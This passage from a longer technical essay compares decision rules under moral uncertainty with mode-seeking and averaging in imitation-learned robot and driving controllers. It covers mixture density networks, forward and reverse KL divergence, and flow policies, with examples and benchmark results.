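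My Favourite Theory also depends on how the agent divides up the theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, a view that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. All 98 versions recommend the same action, but an agent using My Favourite Theory would follow utilitarianism because it has the highest credence of any single theory. Choosing the mode of a continuous distribution can lead to the same problem, because the highest peak may be so narrow that it contains little of the probability. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that if the 98 versions belong together, there must be a principled way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

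Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in earlier work but now rejects it for a different reason. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60 per cent, without knowing which. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory they now favour and 1 on the other. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory will always choose the risky option. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will raise credence in it, so the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same holds if the second theory is true, so someone who follows My Favourite Theory can expect 3.4 instead of 4 whichever theory is correct.

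This argument doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's, but maximising expected choiceworthiness does. After an argument that favours the first theory, the risky option averages 3.4 and the safe one 4. If a unit on the second theory is worth a tenth as much as a unit on the first, the averages become 3.04 and 2.56, so the risky option is now higher. Gustafsson considers any exchange rate arbitrary, because moral theories don't usually include a way to compare their values with those of other theories. The pedestrian example avoids this problem because all its outcomes are measured on one scale.

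MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should still treat moral and factual uncertainty alike when such comparisons are possible. In one example, Sophie is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if the right choice depended on which it was. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field (2019) also uses Jackson cases to argue that apparent differences between moral and factual uncertainty come from details of the examples.

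### Dividing resources in proportion

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a different approach to allocating money or other resources, called Proportionality. Under this approach, someone with 60 per cent credence in a theory uses 60 per cent of the resources as that theory recommends. In their main example, Jane is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme and to local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split her donation, and note that some large philanthropic funders appear to do something similar.

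Proportionality averages the recommended actions. If one theory recommends giving 100 per cent to deworming and the other 0, credences of 60 and 40 per cent lead to 60 per cent for deworming, as squared loss would. Averaging evaluations gives a different answer. Suppose that each theory counts a dollar to its preferred cause as worth five times a dollar to the other. If Jane gives d per cent to deworming, the average choiceworthiness is

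0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises steadily with d, so Jane should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this against maximising expected choiceworthiness. They think an agent facing moral uncertainty should look for a good compromise between theories rather than the best gamble.

A split donation still does some good on both theories, but splitting can also be disastrous. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a mine with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. The agent is evenly divided between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for less, here a quarter as much. Using half the bricks on each shaft would wash debris into both and kill every animal.

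| Action | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, Proportionality recommends the action that is worst on both views, just as squared loss steers the car into the obstacle. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that this reading is absurd and modify the approach. They imagine a representative for each theory, who owns a share of the resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives agree to a deal only if each does better than by acting alone. Among such deals, the agent chooses the one that maximises the product of the representatives' gains, which is called the Nash bargaining solution.

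When a choice can't be divided, each representative's share becomes a chance of making the decision. In the mine case, representatives who don't reach an agreement toss a coin between blocking A and blocking B, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so both gain by agreeing to it. The bargain therefore depends on how each theory values the outcomes, unlike a plain average of the recommendations. But it doesn't always pick the option with the highest average value. If a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, that option is blocking B, which averages 12.5, compared with 12 for blocking neither.

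Bargaining needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying all of one theory's values by ten does not change the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a theory with very little credence can't dominate the decision just because its values are enormous. This insensitivity to scale would be a defect in the pedestrian example, where the costs can be compared and their sizes should affect the choice.

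Sometimes the representatives of competing moral theories cannot reach a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider an agent with 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. If each theory gets a share of the probability equal to the agent's credence in it, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to take whichever action has the highest probability after bargaining, so the agent doesn't push. This alternative is again mode-seeking when the representatives cannot agree.

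Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt raise another objection, which they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to helping homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. One slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The other slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If Jenny considers both decisions together, she can follow each theory on the question where its preference is strong, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If she considers them separately, she can't make that compromise, and any combination may be permissible, including killing the one person and giving the money to the homeless.

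Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can decide both questions at once, so she should bargain over them together. Nobody can decide on a plan for every situation in the rest of her life, so an agent does not have to bargain over everything. They leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

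## Choosing the most likely action

A controller can take the most likely action instead of the average. When the actions form two narrow groups, the most likely action falls within one group rather than in the gap between them. Engineers call this mode-seeking. A policy can learn a distribution with several peaks and pick one when it acts, or its distribution can have a single peak that training moves onto one group of expert actions. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, is an early example of the first approach.

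### How ALVINN chose a direction

ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University to follow roads from camera images, had a row of output units, each assigned to one steering direction. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), explains the problem with using a single output that ranges from sharp left to sharp right. If some image features push the output towards sharp left and others push it towards sharp right, their effects cancel and the van drives straight ahead. ALVINN's training target was a "hill" of activation across neighbouring units, highest at the correct direction. In the version with 30 units, the target for a unit d places from the centre of the hill was e^(−d²/10), which is 1 at the centre, 0.67 two places away and 0.08 five places away.

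With a row of units, squared loss averages each unit's activation separately instead of averaging the steering directions. Suppose that half of the examples at a fork have their hill at unit 8 and half at unit 23. The trained row then keeps both directions, as two hills of half the full height with almost nothing in between. The row's centre of mass is still at 15.5, which is straight ahead, so the steering result depends on how the controller converts the row into a command.

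Pomerleau used three rules to choose a steering direction. The first version, in *ALVINN*, had 45 direction units and steered in the direction of the most active one. A later version, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, had 30 units and used the centre of mass of the hill around the most active unit, which allowed steering directions between two units. In Pomerleau's thesis, the controller found the hill-shaped curve that best fitted the whole row of units and steered towards its peak. All three rules pick one hill. The second also averages, but only within that hill, where averaging is harmless.

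The thesis compared the hill with two other designs on 66 road images, averaging the results over four networks for each design. The mean steering error, measured as curvature, was 0.00297 per metre with the hill, 0.00399 when the target switched on only one unit, and 0.00474 with a single output. The images came from a single-lane road, where usually only one direction is right, so this was a weak test of bimodality. Pomerleau attributed the hill's advantage partly to its smoothness, since a slightly different image requires only a slightly different output.

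Forks were harder. Pomerleau reported that at a fork the first network could output two very different directions, and that the steering command often oscillated between them. When two peaks in the output are almost equally high, a small change in the image can change which one is higher. Picking the higher peak gives a sensible direction for each image, but the van follows neither road if it keeps alternating between the two directions.

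### Mixture density networks

ALVINN's row of units works for one quantity, but a robot arm with seven joints would need a seven-dimensional grid of them. Bishop's mixture density network describes the distribution with a few bell curves instead. Each curve has a weight α, a width σ and a centre μ, and the centre has as many coordinates as the action has components. A mixture of m curves over actions with c components therefore needs (c + 2)m outputs. The network exponentiates the raw outputs for the weights and divides them by their sum, which makes the weights positive and their total 1. It also exponentiates the outputs for the widths, so that they stay positive, and uses the outputs for the centres as they are. The density of a target action t for an input x is then

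p(t | x) = Σ αᵢ(x) φᵢ(t | x)

where φᵢ is the i-th bell curve. Training minimises the average of −ln p(t | x) over the recorded actions, which makes those actions as likely as possible.

This loss does not average the two groups because the curves divide the targets between them. For each target, curve i has a share of the responsibility,

γᵢ = αᵢφᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼφⱼ

and the target pulls the centre of that curve towards itself with a strength of γᵢ(t − μᵢ)/σᵢ². Suppose that early in training two curves of equal weight and width 1 have centres at -0.5 and +0.5, and an expert passes the obstacle at +2. The right-hand curve has 88 per cent of the responsibility, so the target pulls it with a strength of 1.3 and the other curve with a strength of only 0.3. A pass at -2 does the reverse. With equal numbers of both, the curves move apart until each sits on one group. If they started with identical centres,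 widths and weights, they would share every target equally and never separate, but random starting values normally prevent this.

Bishop tested the method on a simulated arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. He drew 1,000 pairs of joint angles for training and another 1,000 for testing, and calculated where each pair put the hand. He then trained networks to predict the joint angles from the hand position. The arm could reach some positions with the elbow either up or down, and others in only one way. The best network trained with squared loss placed the hand with a root-mean-square error of 0.0578 units, almost 6 per cent of the arm's full length. The error for a mixture density network with two curves was 0.0053 units. Bishop selected the best network of each kind by its error on the test positions, which probably makes both figures slightly too low but can hardly explain an elevenfold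 difference. The squared-loss network made its largest errors where both elbow positions were possible, because there it straightened the arm.

In a simpler problem with one input and up to three valid outputs, Bishop took the centre of the curve with the most weight at each input. The result was accurate everywhere, but it jumped from one solution to another where a different curve gained the most weight. ALVINN has trouble at forks for the same reason. A rule that picks the largest of several peaks must switch abruptly when a different peak becomes the largest, even if the network's outputs vary smoothly.

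### The tallest peak and the heaviest one

Bishop gave two ways of choosing a single action from the mixture. One is to take the point of highest density, which for well-separated curves is roughly the centre of the curve with the largest α/σᶜ. The other is to take the centre of the curve with the largest α, which holds the most probability. He considered the second more appropriate when a problem has a few distinct solutions, and noted that it is less sensitive to widths that are underestimated because there were few examples.

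The two choices can differ. Suppose 30 per cent of experts pass an obstacle at about -2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 70 per cent pass at about +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density is 1.20 at -2 and 0.56 at +2, so the taller peak is on the left even though most of the probability is on the right. The table shows the chance that an expert's offset falls within a given distance of each output.

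| Tolerance | Output -2 | Output +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 20% | 11% |
| 0.28 metres | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 metres | 30% | 48% |

The better output is -2 if the tolerance is below about 0.28 metres and +2 if it is above that. The "most likely action" therefore depends on how close two actions must be to count as the same.

The narrow group's advantage grows with the number of components in the action. With one component, the peak at -2 is taller if it has more than a sixth of the probability. With seven components and the same two widths, the ratio of the widths is raised to the seventh power, so the threshold falls to about 1/78,000. With a threshold this low, a few nearly identical recordings could determine what the robot does.

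A narrow peak may also indicate the more difficult action. Perhaps the experts on the left kept within 10 centimetres of one another because they had only 30 centimetres to spare on either side, while those on the right had a metre and a half. If the robot's steering error has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, choosing the highest density sends it left, where it will hit something about 32 per cent of the time, instead of right, where it would almost never hit anything.

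Choosing the curve with the largest weight can select the less common action when the network describes one group with several curves. If 60 per cent of experts go left and the network describes them with two curves of 30 per cent each, the single curve for the 40 per cent who go right has the largest weight. Bishop found that using more curves than necessary did little harm, because the network can switch off the spare ones or let several describe the same group. This holds for the density, but the extra curves can still change which action is chosen. My Favourite Theory has the same problem with 98 versions of one moral view. The remedy is also similar. Adding up the weights of curves that belong together before comparing them solves the problem, but it requires a rule for deciding which ones do.

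Which peak is highest can also depend on the scale engineers use to measure the actions. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers follow a gentle right-hand bend with a curvature of 0.02 per metre, and 20 per cent take a sharp turning with a curvature of 0.1 per metre. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.002 per metre, so the peak for the gentle bend is four times as high as the peak for the sharp turning. The same turns can be described by their radius, which is 1 divided by the curvature. The gentle bend then has a radius of about 50 metres with a standard deviation of about 5 metres, and the sharp turning has a radius of about 10 metres with a standard deviation of about 0.2 metres. The peak for the sharp turning is now about six times as high as the other, although the probabilities of the two groups are still 80 and 20 per cent. Switching from metres to feet would not have this effect,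 because it multiplies every value by the same factor.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Mode-seeking can also take place during training. Many policies output a single bell curve, because it is cheap to compute and easy to sample from. Such a policy cannot match two groups of experts, so the outcome depends on how training measures the mismatch. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

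KL(p‖q) = E_p[ln p(a) − ln q(a)]

where the average is over actions a drawn from p. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order matters. If p describes the experts and q the policy, KL(p‖q) is the forward divergence and KL(q‖p) the reverse divergence.

Forward KL averages over the experts' actions and becomes very large if the policy gives little probability to an action that experts often take. Reverse KL averages over the policy's actions and becomes very large if the policy often takes actions that experts avoid. Reverse KL doesn't directly penalize the policy for leaving out a group of experts.

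Suppose experts are equally likely to pass the obstacle at -2 or +2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres around each position. The table compares two bell curves that a policy could use.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 2.02 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Centre +2, standard deviation 0.3 | 44 | 0.7 |

The broad curve is the best single bell curve by forward KL, although about 38 per cent of the offsets drawn from it fall on the obstacle. The narrow curve scores badly on forward KL because half of the experts pass 4 metres from its centre, which is more than 13 standard deviations. The narrow curve is far better by reverse KL, because it produces only offsets that experts choose.

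The value of 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when the components of a mixture do not overlap, a policy that copies one of them exactly has a reverse KL of −ln π, where π is that component's share of the probability. Reverse KL is therefore lowest for the component with the largest share. If 60 per cent of experts go left and 40 per cent go right, the divergence is 0.51 nats for copying the first group and 0.92 for copying the second. Training may still settle on the right, because a policy that starts there would have to cross the gap to reach the left.

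If the policy cannot copy the component exactly, the poor fit adds to the divergence, and the choice between the tallest peak and the one with the most probability matters again. In the example with unequal widths, a bell curve with an adjustable width does best at +2, where 70 per cent of the probability lies. Its divergence there is 0.36 nats, compared with 1.20 at -2. If engineers fix its standard deviation at 0.1, the divergence rises to 1.49 at +2 but stays at 1.20 at -2, so the narrow group at -2 becomes preferable.

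Behaviour cloning usually trains a policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, with unlimited data, this is equivalent to minimising forward KL. A mixture density network is trained with the same kind of loss, yet it does not drive into the obstacle. With two bell curves, it can match both groups of actions and bring the forward KL almost to zero. Minimising forward KL leads to the middle only when the policy has too few peaks for the data.

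### Experiments with mode-seeking imitation

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argued that in many tasks a policy needs to imitate only one of the experts' modes, and that reverse KL is the right objective for this. Its smallest test had three actions. The expert took *a* or *b* with equal probability and never took *c*. The learner could always take *a*, always take *b*, or follow a mixed policy that took *a* and *b* with a small probability each and *c* the rest of the time. If that small probability is 0.1, the mixed policy takes *c* 80 per cent of the time. Its forward KL is still only 1.6 nats, while the forward KL of always taking *a* is infinite because that policy never takes *b*. The reverse KL of always taking *a* is 0.7 nats, and that of the mixed policy is infinite because it takes *c*.

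In a second test, the learner had to cross a grid of nine squares without entering the undesirable centre square. Ke and colleagues calculated the exact divergences for every possible policy. The best policy by reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes. The best policies by forward KL and by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that underlies the imitation method GAIL, interpolated between those routes. The pattern was the same when the learner estimated the divergences from samples.

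They also trained simulated robots on six harder control tasks. The reverse-KL method earned more reward than GAIL on three and about the same on the others. These results don't show how the method handles bimodality, because the expert demonstrations had only one mode. Training also tended to get stuck, so the researchers mixed in the true reward with a weight of 20 per cent, which is information that pure imitation doesn't have.

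Reverse KL is hard to use with recordings. Forward KL requires the policy's probability for each recorded action, which the policy can compute, whereas reverse KL requires the experts' probability for each action the policy might take, including actions that are not in the recordings. Ke and colleagues estimated reverse KL with a second network trained to distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's. They acknowledged that the ratio this network has to represent can grow without limit, and that a reliable estimate might need an exponentially large number of samples.

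*ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method, adversarial behavioural cloning. It also trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the experts' actions from other actions in the same situations. The policy then adjusts its single output to raise the discriminator's score. Because the score is high near either group of expert actions and low between them, the output moves towards one of the groups. Unlike the method of Ke and colleagues, it learns only from recordings, without the learner acting during training.

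In the first test, experts chose values near -1 or +1. Ordinary behaviour cloning produced -0.07, where the reward was almost zero, while the adversarial method reached one of the peaks. In the second test, an agent in the bottom left corner of a square could head for the top left or the bottom right.

| Recordings | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 routes to the top left | 758 | 778 |
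| 1,000 routes to the bottom right | 779 | 751 |
| Both sets combined | 0.22 | 758 |

The figures are average rewards. With one destination, the methods did about equally well, which suggests that the two destinations caused the failure on the combined set, rather than a general weakness of behaviour cloning. The demonstration is clean, but Hudson and colleagues designed the task for this purpose, with a black square in the centre that ended the episode if the agent entered it.

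The third test used a one-legged hopping robot. Adding 100 recordings of random movement to 200 from a skilled policy cut behaviour cloning's reward from 631 to 10, and the adversarial method's from 622 to 527. The random movements shifted the mean action but not the most common one. So mode-seeking can also help when the expert's actions have only one peak but the data are contaminated. The paper left open whether the method actually minimises reverse KL.

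### Mode-seeking since 2025

Recent work addresses the missing expert probabilities by first training a flexible model of the experts' behaviour and then fitting a simpler policy to it. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), for example, trains a diffusion model on recorded behaviour. This kind of model turns random noise into an action in many small steps. The paper then uses reverse KL to keep a policy with a single bell curve close to the diffusion model, but notes that reverse KL is harder to optimise than forward KL. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (2025) justifies such methods on the grounds that an optimal policy may have several equivalent modes, but a controller needs only one of them when it acts.

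*One-Step Flow Policy* (2026) describes earlier methods that compress a slow diffusion policy into a faster one that produces an action in a single step. Some match the original policy's density with a mode-seeking objective, which gives precise actions but loses variety. Others train the fast policy to be consistent with the original's steps, and these are more prone to averaging when there are several modes.

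A similar problem arises when a small language model learns from a larger one. *MAD-OPD* (2026) argues that, in programming, reverse KL keeps the smaller model from switching mid-function between two correct solutions, such as a recursive and an iterative one. Each solution works, but a combination may not, just as averaging two safe actions can cause a collision. For tasks with several valid action sequences, the paper favors a divergence that retains some of the alternatives.

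In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) studied how much data this kind of training needs. A common method lets the student model act and then compares candidate policies on the situations that arose. They constructed a case where this fails because a bad policy keeps visiting a situation that a good policy handles poorly but would almost never reach by itself. The good policy therefore looks worse, and training never switches to it. Their correction gives less weight to situations that the candidate would rarely reach. They also proved that recordings of the teacher can be as useful as letting the student act, provided the recordings include the probability the teacher gave to each of its actions and no student is vastly more likely than the teacher to produce any sequence. A teacher model can report those probabilities but a human driver can't, so the result does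 not remove the difficulty that Ke and colleagues faced.

Other researchers leave the training alone and look for a peak when the robot acts. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) draws 100 candidate movements from a diffusion policy at each decision, estimates how densely they cluster, and carries out the one in the densest region. On simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate from 84.9 to 88.2 per cent with one network design and from 79.3 to 81.2 per cent with another. Picking the candidate in the emptiest region lowered it to 71.6 and 71.3 per cent. The diffusion policy was not averaging to begin with, so the gain probably comes from avoiding odd candidates rather than from avoiding averages. Which candidate counts as most likely can also depend on the engineers' settings. A movement consists of a position, a rotation and a gripper opening, and engineers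 have to set how close two movements must be in each respect to count as neighbours.

In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly simulates many action sequences, scores them by cost and carries out the beginning of a plan before replanning. The survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that a standard version minimises forward KL to a distribution over good plans, so it tends to cover all of the distribution's modes. Some alternatives use reverse KL, while others cluster the plans, average within each cluster and choose the average with the lowest cost. According to the survey, the standard version usually settles on one mode eventually, but this may be too slow when conditions change quickly, and explicitly seeking a mode can prevent dangerous hesitation. A high peak in this distribution means that the plans around it have low simulated costs,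 whereas in behaviour cloning it means only that many experts acted that way.

### Stakes and the most likely action

The main objection to mode-seeking is that a peak in a distribution over expert actions shows how common an action is, not what happens if it turns out to be wrong. The miners example illustrates the same point, and Bishop made the corresponding point about classification.

Suppose a car reaches a barrier in fog. Only one side is open, and the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that it is the left. If the car goes left and the left is closed, it meets oncoming traffic, with a loss of 1,000. If it goes right and the right is closed, it runs into loose gravel, with a loss of 10. Going left has an expected loss of 300 and going right has an expected loss of 7, so going right is much better even though the right is less likely to be open. The car should go left only if the probability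 that the left is open is more than 99 per cent.

This objection is strong in the unknown-answer case but very weak when both peaks are acceptable and equally good, as with a parked lorry that leaves plenty of room on each side. Between these extremes, both actions may be acceptable but one may be better. For example, drivers might mostly pass on the left out of habit even though the right has more clearance, and a mode-seeking policy would copy them.

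In the hopping robot example, ignoring a minority of the recordings helped because that minority was random noise. But if 2 per cent of drivers braked because they had noticed a child near the road, a policy that follows the majority would discard the most important recordings in the set. Frequency alone isn't enough to tell random noise from a rare but important response.

Datres and colleagues also object to keeping only one mode, even when all the modes are good. A robot left with one way of bending its elbow, for example, has no alternative when an obstacle or a joint limit rules that way out. This objection applies mainly to mode-seeking during training, which permanently discards the other modes. A mixture density network keeps them, so a controller can evaluate each one before choosing.

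Reverse KL has another drawback when the best action is one the experts never took. In the pedestrian example, the car should have braked, but none of the recorded drivers did. Forward KL adds no penalty for where a policy puts the probability it doesn't give to the experts' actions. But reverse KL is infinite for any policy that sometimes brakes, so the property that keeps the car from hitting the obstacle also keeps it from stopping. Ke and colleagues suggested combining imitation with a separate penalty for violating known constraints, such as avoiding obstacles. In the pedestrian example, this would help only if engineers also relaxed the penalty for unfamiliar actions enough to make braking possible.

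## Do trained robot controllers average?

A trained controller averages only if its training recordings contain two widely separated actions for the same observation. Robot engineers have often assumed that human demonstrations contain such pairs. This assumption helped popularize generative policies, which learn a distribution over actions and sample from it. Since 2025, several groups have tested the assumption on the usual benchmarks and found little evidence for it.

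### How a flow policy turns noise into an action

A flow policy starts with random numbers and moves them in small steps until they form an action. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe the usual training procedure. It takes a recorded action a, draws noise z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

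x = ta + (1 − t)z

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the expert's action. The network receives the mixture, the time and the observation, and learns with squared loss to predict a − z, the direction from the noise z to the action a. When the robot acts, there is no recorded action to mix in, so the controller starts with fresh noise. It uses the network to predict the direction, moves the sample a short way in that direction, and repeats this until t reaches 1. Pan and colleagues used nine steps.

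Because the loss is squared, the network still learns an average. But it averages only over the actions that could have produced the mixture x, and x carries information about which group the action came from. Suppose that half of the experts pass the obstacle at -2 metres and half at +2. The expected action for a given x is then

2 tanh(2tx / (1 − t)²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to +1. The ideal direction is this expected action minus x, divided by the remaining time, 1 − t. The table follows a noise value of 0.5 through four steps.

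| Time | Current value | Expected action | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 0.75 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first step moves toward the mean, because pure noise contains no information about the action. The value is then small and positive, which makes +2 the more likely origin, and the later steps move toward it. A noise value of -0.5 follows the mirrored path to -2, so about half of the samples pass the obstacle on each side. If the policy took only one step, it would output 0 for any noise, as a regression policy would. Even with several steps, a noise value of exactly 0 stays at 0 and takes the car into the obstacle.

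Diffusion policies work on the same principle, but their networks learn to predict the noise in a partly noised action.

Both kinds of policy usually turn noise into actions continuously, so some noise values must lead to actions between the two groups. In a related result, Datres and colleagues proved that if the action changes at most L times as fast as the noise, only a limited number of groups can each receive more than a given share of the probability. This maximum falls as the gap between groups grows relative to L. A policy that covers both sides of the obstacle must therefore switch sharply from one side to the other as the noise changes. In the example, the expected action near the middle changes 8 times as fast as x at t = 0.5 and 360 times as fast at t = 0.9. A network that learns too gentle a slope produces more actions in the gap or misses one of the groups.

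### The original case for generative policies

Implicit Behavioral Cloning (2021) trains a network to assign a number, called an energy, to each pair of observation and action, and the robot takes the action with the lowest energy. Passing on the left and passing on the right can both have low energy while driving straight on has high energy, so the method is mode-seeking when the robot acts. Baliesnyi, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, list its promised advantages as sharp switches between actions, distributions with several peaks, and better generalisation from less data. Diffusion Policy followed in 2023, and Pan and colleagues write that several peaks in the demonstrations were also its motivation.

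### Pushing a block and passing side roads

Averaging is easy to produce on a real robot. In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm push an object past an obstacle to a target. They recorded 100 demonstrations, half going left around the obstacle and half going right, and ran 20 trials with each method. The regression policy failed all 20 because it pushed the object straight into the obstacle.

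Two other methods succeeded in 19 and 18 of the 20 trials. The first, which Wang and colleagues developed, draws candidate actions from the recordings, predicts the situation each would lead to, and takes the action whose predicted situation is closest to the goal. The second learns the value of actions from a reward signal. Both methods compare actions by their results, which gives the middle action no advantage.

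The same paper compared regression with Implicit Behavioral Cloning on four ordinary tasks that were not designed to have two solutions. Implicit Behavioral Cloning's ability to represent two peaks made almost no difference on these tasks. Both methods succeeded 70 per cent of the time at pushing, 30 per cent at picking and placing, and 20 per cent at turning a knob. At opening a door, Implicit Behavioral Cloning succeeded 45 per cent of the time and regression 40 per cent.

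Baliesnyi and colleagues looked for averaging in a real car. They trained several steering models on 460 kilometres of human driving, mostly on gravel roads, and tested them in both directions on a 4.3-kilometre section of an Estonian rally route. The models controlled only the steering, and a safety driver took over when the car seemed to be in danger. At three places where a side road joined the route, the researchers recorded whether the car swerved towards it, counting a slight swerve as half a swerve.

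| Model | Swerved towards the side road | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 89% | 1.7 |
| Energy-based | 44% | 2.3 |
| Classification into 512 steering angles | 44% | 3.0 |
| Mixture density network | 33% | 3.7 |

The regression model swerved most often but needed the fewest interventions. It also steered more smoothly than the energy-based model and was the only model that never crashed in a simulated version of the test. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each model made only three runs and the same model could need one intervention in one run and seven in another. But there is no sign in the results that a model with several peaks drives better overall. Baliesnyi and colleagues concluded that following a road involves too few real choices for the extra peaks to matter.

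It is also unclear how much of the swerving was due to averaging. This regression model was trained with absolute loss, so it learned to predict the median rather than the mean. Drivers in the recordings rarely took side roads. If 5 per cent of drivers turn off, the median moves by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of those who stay on the road, which is too small to count as a swerve. The models that could represent several peaks also swerved at a third or more of the side roads, so something else probably contributed, such as difficulty locating the edge of the main road.

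The side roads are more like the unknown-answer case than the two ways round a block. Drivers presumably turned onto them because of where they were going, but the models did not have the destination as an input. On the test route, only staying on the main road was right.

### Regression and flow policies on 28 benchmarks

Pan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that averaging is rare. Earlier comparisons usually gave generative policies newer and larger networks than regression policies, so nobody could tell whether the policy type or the network mattered. Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both, turning a flow network into a regression network by fixing its noise and time inputs at zero. They compared the two on 28 common benchmarks, with observations that included object positions, images, three-dimensional points and language instructions.

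The flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, all of which require precision, such as an insertion task called Tool-Hang. The gap was not large on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, although researchers had often used it as an example of a task with several solutions. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between regression and flow.

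To test whether the flow policies were using several peaks, Pan and colleagues chose ambiguous moments and drew many actions for the same observation. In Push-T, for example, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where going left is as good as going right. The samples formed a single cluster each time, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

They then replaced the flow policy's random sample with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had learned two distant peaks, the averaged action should have fallen in the gap between them.

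| Task | Random sample | Average of 64 samples | Noise fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Averaging lowered the scores by only 0.02 to 0.04. Fixing the noise at zero made even less difference, although with two equal peaks it would also produce the action midway between them, as it does for the obstacle.

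In a third test, Pan and colleagues removed any disagreement from the demonstrations by recording a new dataset from a trained flow policy acting without noise, so that the same observation always led to the same action. Flow policies trained on the new data succeeded 72 per cent of the time and regression policies 64 per cent, compared with 78 and 58 per cent on the original human demonstrations. Flow therefore kept an advantage even when there was nothing to average. The gap shrank by more than half, from 20 points to 8, though Pan and colleagues describe the narrowing as slight. The new data may also have been easier to copy in other ways, for instance because they lacked human hesitation and tremor, so the 12-point drop was not necessarily due to averaging.

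### Why conflicting actions rarely meet

Pan and colleagues attribute these results to the number of measurements in each observation. Two demonstrators may take different routes, but hardly ever from exactly the same observation. Dividing each of d measurements into just two ranges gives 2^d combinations. The version of Push-T that uses positions instead of images has 24 measurements, and so about 17 million combinations. Datres and colleagues trained on it with 206 demonstrations.

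The policy can then fit both demonstrations by going left for one observation and right for a slightly different one. Regression policies can learn such switches too. Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot slightly and measured how much the chosen action changed. It changed somewhat more with regression policies than with flow policies in all the tasks they tested. In Kitchen, where a robot arm completes several chores in any order, regression policies produced about as many different orders as flow policies did. A regression policy has no randomness of its own, so this variety came from small differences between situations.

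This makes averaging rarer but doesn't rule it out. The output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously with its input. If a regression policy passes at -2 metres for one observation and +2 for another, it must output 0 somewhere on any continuous path between them. If the switch is sharp, only a narrow band of observations produces dangerous outputs. A benchmark with a few hundred trials may never include one of these observations, but a fleet of cars would eventually encounter one.

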